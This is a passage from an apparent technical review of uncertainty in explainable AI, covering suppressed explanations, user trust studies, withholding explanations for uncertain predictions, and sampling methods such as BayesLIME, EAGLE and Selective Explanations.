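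An unsuppressed explanation would let the user find the problem. Ignoring x₁ changes the model's output from 1 to −1, so the prediction depends on the doubtful reading. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who reasoned this way. They randomly marked a quarter of the features as untrustworthy, and the simulated users rejected a prediction if it changed after those features were removed from the explanation. On reviews of books and DVDs, the simulated users identified untrustworthy predictions better with LIME's explanations than with the alternatives. Users can't make this check if suppression hides the doubtful feature's real weight.

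### The wine study

Wang, Zhang and Lim then tested both approaches on people who judged wines with help from a system and its explanations. The analysis included 131 participants, with 15 wines in each condition.

With the ordinary explanation, people made an average of 12.6 correct decisions out of 15. Suppression raised that average by 1.29, to about 13.9, and raised the average trust rating from 1.35 to 1.92. When people were shown the uncertainty instead, they took about 3 seconds longer per decision and were no more accurate.

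Suppression removed more than half of the mistakes by changing only the explanation, not the model. But the system was right on every wine that participants saw, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have got all 15 right without reading an explanation. We therefore cannot tell from this study whether suppression improved people's judgement or just made them defer to the system more often.

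These two possibilities have very different consequences once the system makes mistakes. Suppose there are two possible answers, and that suppression simply makes people follow the system on 92.6% of cases instead of 84%, whether it is right or wrong. If the system has accuracy a, people's accuracy changes by

8.6 × (2a − 1) percentage points.

This is a gain of 8.6 points for a perfect system, 5.2 points for one that is right 80% of the time, and nothing for one that is right half the time. When the system is wrong, people's accuracy falls from 16% to 7.4%. More deference can therefore improve average accuracy while making people worse at catching errors, which is a common reason for having a person check the output.

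Explanations that give less credit to a doubtful reading might still improve people's judgement. They might be easier to compare with what people know about wine, and people might then reject wrong predictions more often too. Testing this would require wines on which a faulty reading had misled the system. Wang, Zhang and Lim did not test whether people's trust was appropriate, and they expect that suppression could lead to inappropriate trust in wrong predictions.

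Participants could see the original explanation by hovering over the suppressed one, but the researchers told them to use the suppressed version for their decisions. This instruction may have caused some of the extra trust.

### A different purpose and a way back

Wang, Zhang and Lim answer the objection about faithfulness by arguing that a suppressed explanation serves a different purpose from an ordinary one. It should help people make a decision despite uncertain measurements, while the original explanation remains available to anyone who needs to know what the model did.

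This distinction is reasonable, and similar to the one Marx and colleagues draw between explaining a particular model and learning about the subject of the data. A winemaker who wants to know which properties go with good wine may find a precise measurement more useful than a noisy one with a large weight in the model, but an engineer looking for the cause of a wrong prediction needs the original explanation.

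However, the person judging a prediction has something in common with both, because they want to know about the wine and also have to decide whether to believe this system about it. The model's dependence on a doubtful reading is important evidence for that decision. The option to view the original helps only if people know that the two versions can disagree and take the time to compare them. A tool could instead display the original automatically whenever suppression changes the order of the main features or the sign of the total. This would alert the user to the conflict in the example with outputs of 1 and −0.6.

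Penalizing the predictor removes the conflict because the user sees the weights the model actually uses. We can infer little from the wine result about how people would respond to such a system, because its predictions would change too.

### Trust in what looks certain

Later studies give some reason to suspect that people respond to how certain a system looks. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) tested Unsupervised DeepView with 196 people. This method maps a whole dataset, marks the cases on which a model is uncertain or easy to mislead, and shows a few of them as examples.

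The 100 people who saw the maps compared two models for recognizing handwritten digits. Both had the same stated accuracy, but one map showed many more uncertain cases. People rated the more certain model as more trustworthy, giving it an average of 2.91 and the other 3.51 on a scale from 1 (most favourable) to 6 (least favourable).

Newen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method helps people match their trust to how trustworthy a model is. The evidence for that is limited. The more certain model also labelled its examples more sensibly, marking badly written digits as uncertain, while the other did the opposite. Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 had looked at the number of uncertain points and 29 at whether the labels on the examples made sense. Judging by the number of uncertain points would favour any model that displays little uncertainty, including an overconfident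 one. Suppression could mislead people who judge this way, because it makes an explanation look more certain without making the model more reliable.

The maps also had no clear advantage over plain numbers. The other 96 people, who saw only accuracy figures, were about as satisfied with their explanation and trusted it about as much. A baseline test showed that numbers alone could guide trust to some extent. All participants compared a model with 99% accuracy in testing and 80% in validation to one with 95% and 90%, and they preferred the second (2.37 compared with 2.95), as the researchers had intended. Newen and colleagues also report more mistrust of the maps, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

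In *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, Zukerman and Maruf found that people's acceptance of predictions depended mainly on the model's stated confidence. Explanations that included the uncertainty got better ratings in several respects. That is useful if the stated confidence is correct, but it doesn't protect against a system that is confident and wrong.

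In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's predictions about 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had influenced it. Every set of 15 contained right and wrong predictions, including a wrong one made with high confidence, so the researchers could compare people's trust with how well the AI had performed.

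The introduction that people read beforehand had five versions, one of which warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot. Only this warning reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance. The match did not improve as people worked through the 15 cases. Differences between the sets of photographs mattered much more than differences between the introductions.

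All participants saw the reliability score, so the experiment does not show whether displaying it was better than omitting it. It does give some reason to doubt that people would learn the limits of a suppressed explanation just by using it, at least in a short session. The warning that had an effect described how a small change in the input could alter the output. Suppression hides this kind of sensitivity when the change is a measurement error.

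### Making the uncertainty useful

Showing the uncertainty avoids the conflict with faithfulness, but the wine study found that it didn't improve accuracy. The displayed uncertainty may also be wrong. It is easy to calculate for a linear formula, where an error of 0.8 in a feature with a weight of 2 makes that feature's contribution uncertain by 1.6, but harder for neural networks. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) reports that explanation methods often fail to carry uncertainty in the input or the model reliably through to the feature scores, so a narrow range around a score may be falsely reassuring.

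People can also misread a correct display. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of staffing needs on 16 hospital employees, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their jobs. A shaded band around each forecast showed the range of likely values, and an information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

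The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed days and wrongly named ones. With the band visible, participants scored 0.94 for finding days on which the shift plan needed changing. They scored only 0.38 for finding the days with the least uncertain forecast of care needs, and 0.31 for the days with the most uncertain forecast of staff absences. A view of how past forecasts had turned out raised the staff-absence score to 0.50 but lowered the care-needs score to 0.28, a change that could be due to chance.

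The band also reduced confidence in decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale, without significantly improving task performance. Lower confidence would help if people had been overconfident, but the study found no significant link between confidence and performance. Rollwagen and colleagues drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the experiment tests how people read uncertainty and provides little evidence about the quality of real estimates.

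Explanations can also show uncertainty by giving a range. A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the model to give another answer, and an interval version gives a range of input values instead of one. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied on the AI more with interval explanations than with none, but the effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features. It may also disappear when measurements are poor, since the user may then lack information that the explanation depends on. As in the wine study, greater reliance helps only if the AI is right.

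Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, use an explanation to show which feature makes a prediction uncertain. Their method, egRUE, trains a second network to reconstruct the input from the predictor's internal representation. A feature that this network reconstructs badly is probably unlike the training data. The method multiplies each feature's reconstruction error by its share of influence on the prediction, and the sum of these products is the overall uncertainty:

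uncertainty = Σ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| × ωⱼ,

where x̂ⱼ is the reconstructed value of feature j and ωⱼ is its share of influence. Like the penalty in *Show or Suppress?*, this combines a feature's uncertainty with its weight. But egRUE shows the user where the product is large, while the penalty makes it small.

In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man. The overall uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker", 0.24 from his sex and 0.11 from alcohol. An oncologist responded that doctors needed to know how much he smoked, not just whether he did. An explanation constrained to rely less on uncertain features might have shifted credit from smoking to something else, and the doctor would have had less reason to ask about his smoking.

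Reconstruction error differs from measurement error, though. The record may be right that the man smokes, and the high score does not prove that a more detailed answer would have corrected the prediction. The quality of the estimate also varies. On colorectal cancer data, egRUE had a correlation of 0.60 with the model's errors, compared with 0.70 for plain entropy.

Five medical experts tried the method. When they saw only an overall uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions 40% of the time. When they also saw an explanation of where the uncertainty came from, they became more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones that the method had flagged as uncertain. Unlike the wine study, this test included wrong predictions, so it could distinguish better judgement from general deference, but five people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

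## Withholding explanations where the model lacks data

Exact measurements do little to improve a prediction when the case is unlike anything in the model's training data. Suppose a bank trained its loan model almost entirely on salaried employees, and a self-employed fishing boat owner applies. She may report her income to the cent, but the prediction is still close to a guess. SHAP gives every feature a score anyway, and the explanation looks as authoritative as one for a typical employee. Two recent proposals would withhold such an explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high.

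### Choosing the explanation by the kind of uncertainty

In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Bounia and colleagues propose a rule with two steps:

1. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the tool withholds the explanation and shows a message that the model lacks training on such cases.
2. Otherwise, the choice depends on aleatoric uncertainty. The tool shows a counterfactual if it is high and a feature attribution if it is low.

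The counterfactual here is the most similar training case whose label differs from the model's prediction. For a rejected applicant, it would be the most similar past applicant who got a loan. Because this is a real person's record, it cannot contain an impossible combination of values.

The first step is needed because an explanation describes the model, which is a reliable guide to the world only where it had data to learn from. The second step concerns regions with plenty of data. Where the classes mix, a small change can flip the prediction, so attributions may involve many features and differ between similar cases. A case with the other outcome is likely to be nearby and provide a useful comparison. Where the classes are well separated, attributions should involve fewer features and vary less between similar cases, but the nearest case with another outcome may be too different to be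 informative.

One weakness in the definition of a counterfactual is that it uses the neighbour's recorded label and ignores the model's prediction for that neighbour. The bank may have approved a past applicant whom the model would reject. Her record then shows that similar people had different outcomes, but not what would change the model's prediction. Such disagreements between label and prediction are most likely where the classes mix, which is where the rule calls for counterfactuals.

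### Correlations on ten datasets

Zhu and colleagues tested the second step on ten datasets with 150 to 596 cases each. The model predicted the majority label among the seven most similar training cases. They compared three ways of estimating uncertainty:

- The belief-based estimator uses the distances and labels of the seven nearest training cases.
- The centroid-based estimator uses the distances to the average case of each class.
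- The ensemble estimator applies the entropy decomposition to a random forest, a set of decision trees trained on resampled data.

Counterfactuals were usually closer where aleatoric uncertainty was higher. With the belief-based estimator, the correlation between uncertainty and distance ranged from −0.45 to −0.89. This is partly a result of how the estimator works, since a close neighbour with another label both raises the estimate and serves as the counterfactual. The ensemble estimator, which is a more independent check, gave correlations from −0.69 to +0.30, with a median of −0.13. On two datasets its correlations were positive, the opposite of the expected direction.

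For attributions, the researchers made 30 slightly altered copies of each case and measured how much the SHAP scores changed relative to the change in the input. The largest ratio is the case's instability, which should rise with aleatoric uncertainty. They calculated the correlation between instability and aleatoric uncertainty for all cases, and again after rejecting the 30% with the highest epistemic uncertainty, because estimates of aleatoric uncertainty are less reliable where data are sparse. The averages below are calculated from the published correlations.

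| Estimator | Average correlation, all cases | After rejecting 30% | Datasets where it rose / stayed the same / fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-based | 0.21 | 0.43 | 8 / 2 / 0 |
| Centroid-based | 0.20 | 0.24 | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Ensemble | 0.32 | 0.27 | 4 / 1 / 5 |

Some correlations changed a lot. On Wine (178 wines in three classes), the belief-based correlation rose from −0.31 to 0.52. On Iris (150 flowers), the ensemble correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.17.

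These numbers measure how well aleatoric uncertainty predicts instability among the remaining cases. That prediction can improve even if the rejected explanations were no worse than the others, so the numbers provide little evidence about whether rejection removes bad explanations. A direct test would compare the stability of the rejected and accepted explanations. Zhu and colleagues instead plot how many explanations each threshold would reject and illustrate the benefit with two examples.

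The first example is the most uncertain case in a dataset about identifying types of glass. SHAP gave the most credit to its barium content and refractive index, both of which were far from typical of the training data. The second is the most uncertain image for a network trained to read handwritten digits on only 2,000 of the 60,000 available training images. The researchers judged its counterfactual meaningless. A threshold that rejects 30% of cases would mostly reject cases less extreme than these. The glass explanation may also have been correct, since a faithful explanation has to include an unusual barium value if the model relied on it.

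### What deferral saves

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, suggest two ways to use epistemic uncertainty to allocate computation to explanations. A system with limited computing time could defer, and so withhold, explanations of uncertain cases. A system that has to explain everything could use a method that needs little computation for most cases and a more demanding one for the uncertain ones.

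An uncertain case would therefore get either no computation or the most computation. The second option makes sense only if the more compute-intensive method explains such cases better. Extra computation can reduce the explainer's errors, but it cannot supply data the model never had. Mikriukov and colleagues did not test the second option.

For deferral, the cost relative to explaining every case is

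q = m/d + (1 − ν),

where m is the number of model evaluations needed to estimate uncertainty, d is the number needed for an explanation, and ν is the share of cases deferred. Take a neural network that needs 50 passes with random dropout for the uncertainty estimate and 5,000 evaluations for a LIME explanation. Deferring half of the cases gives

q = 50/5,000 + (1 − 0.5) = 0.51,

a saving of 49%. The estimate itself adds only 1% to the cost, so deferral saves computation as soon as it affects more than 1% of cases. For a random forest, the disagreement between trees is a by-product of the prediction. There is less to save in that case, because a fast version of SHAP for trees already makes explanations cheap.

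Withholding half of the explanations at random would result in a slightly smaller loss, 0.50. The uncertainty estimate is useful only if it identifies the explanations that users are better off without.

### How many more explanations are stable

To test this, Mikriukov and colleagues trained random forests on three datasets: Wine Quality (good or poor ratings from chemical measurements), Dry Bean (seven varieties) and Rice (two varieties). They took 500 test cases from each and added random noise at ten levels, from 2% to 20% of each feature's standard deviation. They then compared the SHAP rankings of the features with and without noise.

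Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. They called an explanation stable if τ was at least 0.7, which means at least 85% of the pairs kept their order. Wine Quality has 11 features and so 55 pairs, of which at most 8 could swap in a stable explanation.

With half of the cases deferred, 73.5% of the remaining explanations were stable on Wine Quality, 99.6% on Dry Bean and 100% on Rice. How good these results are depends on how many explanations would have been stable without deferral. The published precision (the share of explanations shown that are stable) and recall (the share of all stable explanations that are shown) give the answer:

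share stable without deferral = precision × (1 − ν) / recall.

For Wine Quality, this is 0.735 × 0.5/0.570, or about 64%.

| | Wine Quality | Dry Bean | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable without deferral | 64% | 81% | 88% |
| Stable among the half shown | 73.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Stable among the half withheld | 55% | 63% | 75% |

Deferral therefore raised the share of stable explanations by about 9, 19 and 12 percentage points, but most of the withheld explanations were stable too. For Dry Bean and Rice, deferring half was more than necessary, because deferring 30% already made 98.9% and 99.8% of the remaining explanations stable. On Wine Quality, even deferring 90% raised the share only to 93.2%. With a perfect estimate, withholding only 36%, 19% and 12% of the explanations would have removed every unstable one.

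The estimate also probably doesn't detect a lack of data specifically. It is the variance of the trees' predicted probabilities, and deep trees often predict values near 0 or 1. If every tree predicted exactly 0 or 1, and a share p of them predicted 1, the variance would be p(1 − p). This depends only on how close the vote is, so an ambiguous case and an unfamiliar one that both split the trees 60 to 40 would get the same value, 0.24. The forest's average uncertainty was by far the highest on Wine Quality, where the researchers blame noise from subjective ratings. The estimate can still help find unstable explanations, but some of them are probably unstable because of noise.

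### Noise affects both measures

Mikriukov and colleagues report correlations for many more combinations of models, explanation methods and disturbances. For each combination, they disturbed the inputs at several strengths, averaged the uncertainty and the stability at each strength, and correlated the two averages. Most correlations were strongly negative. In a test on photographs of tomato leaves with seven noise levels, the correlation was −1.0 for both explanation methods.

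A rank correlation of −1 between average uncertainty and average explanation stability is nearly automatic when noise is increased step by step, because noise steadily raises uncertainty and disturbs explanations. By this test, the noise level itself would predict stability perfectly, but it is the same for every case at a given step, so it cannot be used to decide which explanations to withhold.

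The deferral experiment has a milder form of this problem. It pools all ten noise levels and measures uncertainty on the noisy inputs, so some of the deferred cases may have been the noisier copies. Catching those would be useful if the quality of incoming data varies, but the results probably overstate how well the method can tell equally clean cases apart.

A comparison of individual cases avoids the problem. The researchers measured uncertainty on clean inputs, divided the cases into thirds, picked 50 from each third and added the same amounts of noise to each. On all three datasets and at all three noise levels, explanations in the most uncertain third were clearly the least stable, while the other two thirds differed less. This is the best evidence for the method, though it covers only random forests with SHAP.

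Deferral worked less well for a neural network explained with LIME. The table shows the average τ among the remaining explanations.

| Share deferred | Wine Quality | Dry Bean | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.747 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.692 | 0.811 |
| 70% | 0.722 | 0.712 | 0.828 |

On the Wine Quality dataset, deferring 70% of cases left users with fewer explanations, and the remaining ones were slightly less stable. Mikriukov and colleagues describe the stability as nearly constant and attribute this to uncertainty estimates that vary too little between cases to separate them well. That cannot be the whole reason, because uncertainty varied more relative to its average for this network than for the random forest, and deferral helped the forest on the same data. LIME's random sampling may have contributed, since the model's uncertainty does not reflect it.

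*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit for ordinary confidence. The researchers repeatedly explained the same predictions of the same models and compared confident predictions (a probability of at least 90% for one of two classes) with uncertain ones (between 40% and 60%). Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more between runs. On a large credit dataset, however, explanations of confident predictions varied more for several types of model. The researchers suspect that many features in that dataset had small, nearly equal scores, so slight fluctuations changed their order. The study did not measure epistemic uncertainty, but low epistemic uncertainty would not rule out such near-ties either.

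### The feature-removal test

A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, so Mikriukov and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed much more in cases with low epistemic uncertainty, so they conclude that the explanations for those cases were more faithful.

However, a confident prediction can fall further than an uncertain one. The researchers measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at a probability of 50% and grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%. Suppose the log-odds are just the sum of three features' contributions, and the explanation reports those contributions exactly.

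| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 3, 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 |
| Log-odds | 5 | 1 |
| Probability | 99% | 73% |
| Probability without the top feature | 88% | 60% |
| Squared change in log-odds | 9 | 0.36 |

Both explanations are perfectly faithful, yet the one for the confident prediction scores 25 times as high. In probability, the changes are 11 points for the confident prediction and 13 for the uncertain one, so the uncertain one's explanation would score slightly higher. Mikriukov and colleagues chose log-odds because probabilities near 100% barely change even when an important feature is removed. That problem is real, but log-odds favour confident predictions, which a forest usually makes when its trees agree.

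Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, examined explanations of 600 pedestrian detections in driving videos. The faithfulness score adds up how strongly the detector still responds as the most important pixels are removed, so a lower score means a more faithful explanation. This score rose with the strength of the detection (correlation 0.70 to 0.82), which made explanations of strong detections look less faithful. Mikriukov and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their score improves when the response falls a lot, while Florez-Zela's worsens when a lot of the response remains, and both the fall and the remainder grow with the strength of the prediction. Florez-Zela therefore compares only detections of similar strength.

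Even that may not be enough. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) give an example of two simple formulas that produce the same output for the same input. The exact explanation scores 0.90 for the first and 0.75 for the second, only because the first relies mostly on a single feature. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of removing the features could produce. The Rice data has seven features, so there are only 5,040 orders to try.

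Removing random features is a simpler check. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found that removal scores were often higher on unfamiliar kinds of text, although they had expected explanations to be less faithful there. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, one explanation method scored 0.16 on other Yelp reviews and 0.21 and 0.23 on two sets of film reviews. Random attributions scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19, so the method scored 0.04 higher than random each time. The random group in Mikriukov and colleagues' test consisted of randomly chosen cases, but their features were still removed in SHAP's order.

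Another option is to ignore the size of the changes. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes a removal test that ranked deepfake detectors in the opposite order to every other measure, because the better detectors gave scores close to 1. The replacement test removes each of 64 image patches separately and checks whether the patches the explanation ranks highest have the largest effects. In the three-feature example, both explanations would get a perfect score.

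*Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* (Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues) used a similar correlation on the Adult income data. For exact Shapley values, the correlation averaged 0.00 for ordinary cases and −0.01 for unusually uncertain ones. Exact Shapley values should score above zero, so the measure may not have worked, and the result is weak evidence in either direction. Attributions for the uncertain cases varied over five times as much between retrained models. But SHAP scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, so models that give different predictions for a case will usually give different scores too.

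Mikriukov and colleagues' second test of faithfulness has a different problem. They added random features to the data, retrained the models and found that explanations attributed more importance to these features in uncertain cases. If the model used the random features in those cases, the explanations were accurate and the flaw was in the model.

Theoretical results also show that a prediction's certainty does not guarantee a faithful explanation, so the explanation itself has to be tested. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proves that a reliable and a compromised model can have identical coverage, accuracy and calibration but differ in the quality of their explanations. Similarly, Black and colleagues proved that two networks can give the same answers with completely different gradients.

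### When people most want an explanation

People often want an explanation because a prediction looks doubtful. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) want explanations to show why a model fails as well as why it succeeds. Florez-Zela notes that in pedestrian detection, the low-confidence cases are the ones that matter for safety. A tool that explains only well-supported predictions would be least helpful in these cases.

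Zhu and colleagues reply that high epistemic uncertainty is itself an explanation: "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training". This may be more useful than a list of feature scores to someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction. Cresswell supports part of this argument, warning that an explanation of a highly uncertain prediction can give a false impression of confidence.

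The message is the same for every rejected case, though, and does not identify what the model relied on. The boat owner cannot learn from it whether her irregular income or her lack of an employer counted against her. If the bank still turns her down, she is subject to the decision without an explanation for it. Withholding the explanation makes more sense if the system also withholds the prediction and passes her application to a person. That person might still want to see the attribution, with a warning, to find out what went wrong.

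The message "the model lacks training" can also be false. If the trees disagree because wine tasters disagree, more ratings of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, and the message could lead a developer to try the wrong remedy.

Explanations of uncertain predictions can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much language models' explanations of their own answers help to predict their behaviour. Among leading proprietary models, the explanations helped more when the model stated high confidence, while smaller open-weight models showed no consistent pattern. Even at low stated confidence, the explanations improved the predictions by 4.5 percentage points. Marjanović and colleagues added noise to the inputs of smaller language models and found that high uncertainty did not necessarily mean less agreement between the explanations and the words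 that people had marked as important, though such agreement does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

Mikriukov and colleagues suggest showing the uncertainty beside each explanation when users need one for every case. A more specific message would also help. In the glass example, the tool could report that the model has seen few samples with such a barium content and refractive index, which would give a chemist something to check. This requires an uncertainty estimate that can be traced to individual features, like the one egRUE provides for patients. The variance of a forest's predictions can't be traced this way.

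A single threshold could also withhold explanations from some groups more often than others, as it can with answers. If the bank withheld the most uncertain tenth of its explanations, nearly all salaried employees might still get one while most boat owners did not.

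## Recomputing explanations that are probably inaccurate

A LIME or SHAP explanation can be unreliable even when the model has plenty of data and its prediction is confident, because both methods run the model on only a sample of altered inputs. Hwang and colleagues found that, for some confident predictions, SHAP's feature rankings differed between runs about as much as random rankings would. In such cases the uncertainty comes from the explainer, so a system can compute a better explanation instead of withholding the first one.

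Recomputing explanations takes time, so the system needs a way to choose which ones to recompute. Mikriukov and colleagues suggested using the model's uncertainty for this. A more direct approach is to estimate the explainer's error, though this does not show how the scores would change if developers retrained the model.

### An interval for each score

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) explains a prediction about one person in COMPAS, a dataset on whether US defendants were arrested again. LIME's feature importance scores with 100 altered copies of the person's record contradicted its scores with 2,000. The paper's own method, BayesLIME, adds an interval to each score. With 100 copies, the intervals overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000, they were narrow enough to show that being female mattered most.

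BayesLIME assumes that the model's output for an altered copy is

y = φ·z + ε,

where z lists the features that are present, φ contains their scores, and ε is an error that tends to be larger for copies further from the original. From the observed outputs it calculates a posterior for the scores. BayesSHAP does the same for Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates the scores by fitting a weighted linear formula. The centre of each interval is the score that LIME or Kernel SHAP would give for the same copies, so the intervals require no extra runs of the model.

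Slack and colleagues checked the intervals against scores calculated from 10,000 copies. Depending on the dataset, 95% intervals calculated from 100 copies contained those scores 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% of the time for BayesSHAP.

The posterior also gives an estimate of how many more copies an explanation needs. After S copies, narrowing a 95% interval to the score plus or minus W takes about

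G = 4s² / [π̄ × (W/1.96)²] − S

more, where s² is the average squared gap between the formula and the model's outputs, and π̄ is the copies' average closeness weight. The 4 appears because each copy includes a feature with probability one half, which gives that feature a variance of 1/4. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in this formula it is half the width.

Suppose 200 copies give s² = 0.05 and an average weight of 0.5. An interval of ±0.05 requires about 615 copies in total, or 415 more. An interval of ±0.025 requires about 2,460 in total, because halving the width quadruples the number of copies needed.

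On images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimated number of copies ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the widest intervals tested, and from 200 to 20,000 for narrower ones. Using the same number for every image would therefore waste computation on some and be far too few for others. When the researchers used the estimated number, the intervals were close to the requested width.

### Choosing informative copies

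The number of runs needed also depends on which copies the explainer picks. Slack and colleagues' focused sampling generates many candidate copies and mostly runs the model on those where the formula's prediction is least certain. For photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling came within a set distance of the 10,000-copy explanation after 300 runs, while random sampling needed more than 450.

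With focused sampling, explanations were on average 53% more stable under small changes to the input than LIME and SHAP explanations, although BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on German credit data. The scores would be the same for the same copies, so the greater stability must come from the choice of copies.

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, argue that focused sampling overlooks how far a candidate is from the original input. Their method, EAGLE, picks the candidates with the highest value of

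π(z) × zᵀVz,

where π(z) is the candidate's closeness weight and V is a matrix that describes how uncertain the current scores are. They show that this choice gives the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the scores.

Suppose the variance is 0.09 for feature A's score and 0.01 for feature B's, and the errors are unrelated. Then zᵀVz is 0.09 for a candidate that contains only A and 0.01 for one that contains only B, so focused sampling favours the first. But if the first is so far from the original that its weight is 0.1, it would have little effect on the fit. If the second has a weight of 1, EAGLE's values are 0.009 and 0.010, so it picks the second.

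Chugh and colleagues took 50 cases from each of six datasets, explained each case several times with 500 copies per explanation, and compared the lists of the five most important features between runs. The table gives the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists that share four of their five features score 0.67.

| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | Best earlier method | EAGLE |
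|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 (Tilia) | 0.80 |
| German credit | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.72 (Tilia) | 0.78 |
| Adult income | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 (Tilia) | 0.82 |
| Telescope signals | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 (BayLIME) | 0.79 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 (BayesLIME) | 0.86 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.92 (GLIME) | 0.83 |

EAGLE was the most stable on four datasets and the second most stable on the other two. Tilia, which replaces the linear formula with a small decision tree, was more stable on COMPAS, and GLIME, which samples closer to the input, was more stable on photographs. Part of EAGLE's lead over LIME may come from its prior, which pulls the scores towards zero. Chugh and colleagues found that strengthening this pull made explanations more consistent, up to a point.

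The table also casts doubt on the earlier 53% figure. BayesLIME with focused sampling was no more repeatable than LIME on the four tabular datasets, and only slightly more repeatable on images. Slack and colleagues changed the input while Chugh and colleagues only repeated the run, so the two tests measure different things, but a large benefit from better sampling should appear in both.

Chugh and colleagues plot 90% intervals for one person from the German credit data and one from the Adult income data. EAGLE's intervals were the narrowest for every feature, but the plots don't give numerical widths. After 500 copies, their overall measure of precision was about 1.5 times as high for EAGLE as for BayesLIME, which corresponds to intervals roughly 18% narrower if the noise is equal. EAGLE reached BayesLIME's 500-copy precision with 310 to 390 copies. Narrower intervals are an improvement only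 if they still contain the right value often enough, which a comparison of widths doesn't test.

Choosing the copies also takes time. On COMPAS, an explanation with 500 copies took 0.11 seconds with LIME, 8.2 with EAGLE and 14.6 with BayesLIME. In 8 seconds, LIME could use roughly 40,000 random copies, which would probably give a more precise explanation than 500 well-chosen ones. EAGLE makes sense mainly when each run of the model is slow or expensive.

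### Explainers that predict the scores

Amortised explainers avoid sampling at explanation time. Developers train a network to predict the feature scores directly from the input, so most of the computation happens in advance. An early example is *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021), which is designed to estimate all of a case's Shapley values in one pass.

Exact scores for training such a network would usually take too long to compute. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim et al., 2024) shows that noisy estimates that are faster to compute can replace them if their errors average to zero. A network that minimizes squared error learns the average of the estimates it sees for similar inputs. If the true score is 0.4 and the estimates are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, their average is correct, and the noise only makes training slower. If every estimate is 0.1 too high, the network learns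 0.5, and more training data will not correct it.

Trained explainers are fast, but they can be less faithful than slower methods. *GRAIL* (2026) reports that an exact calculation took 17.9 seconds to explain one heartbeat in an electrocardiogram, and that a trained explainer took about a thousandth of that time. But the trained explainer's faithfulness score was 0.556, compared with 0.872 for the exact calculation. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), an amortised explainer for text was more faithful than Kernel SHAP with 200 samples but less faithful than Kernel SHAP with 2,000.

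### How Selective Explanations works

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) combines fast explanations with slower, sampled ones. It uses only the fast explanation for most cases and adds a sampled one when the fast one is probably inaccurate.

The first step is to estimate how wrong the fast explanation is likely to be. One option, deep uncertainty, is to train the fast explainer 20 times with different random seeds and average the variance of its scores. The other, learned uncertainty, is to train a second network to predict the squared distance between the fast explanation and a sampled one. This needs only one extra network, but the sampled explanation is noisy, so the squared distance is, on average, the fast explanation's squared error plus the sampling noise. The second network may therefore flag some cases because sampling is noisy there, and recomputing would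 help those cases least.

The second step sets the threshold. The operator decides what share of cases to recompute and finds the matching threshold on the calibration set, as for an image classifier with a chosen coverage. If a sampled explanation takes n runs of the model and a share α of cases keeps the fast one, the average cost is

1 + (1 − α)n

runs, counting the fast explainer as one. Their sampling method for text adds the words back in 12 random orders, which takes 1,201 runs for a text of 100 words or word pieces. Recomputing 20% of such texts costs about 241 runs per text on average.

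In the third step, the system combines the two explanations of a doubtful case instead of discarding the fast one:

combined = λ × fast + (1 − λ) × sampled.
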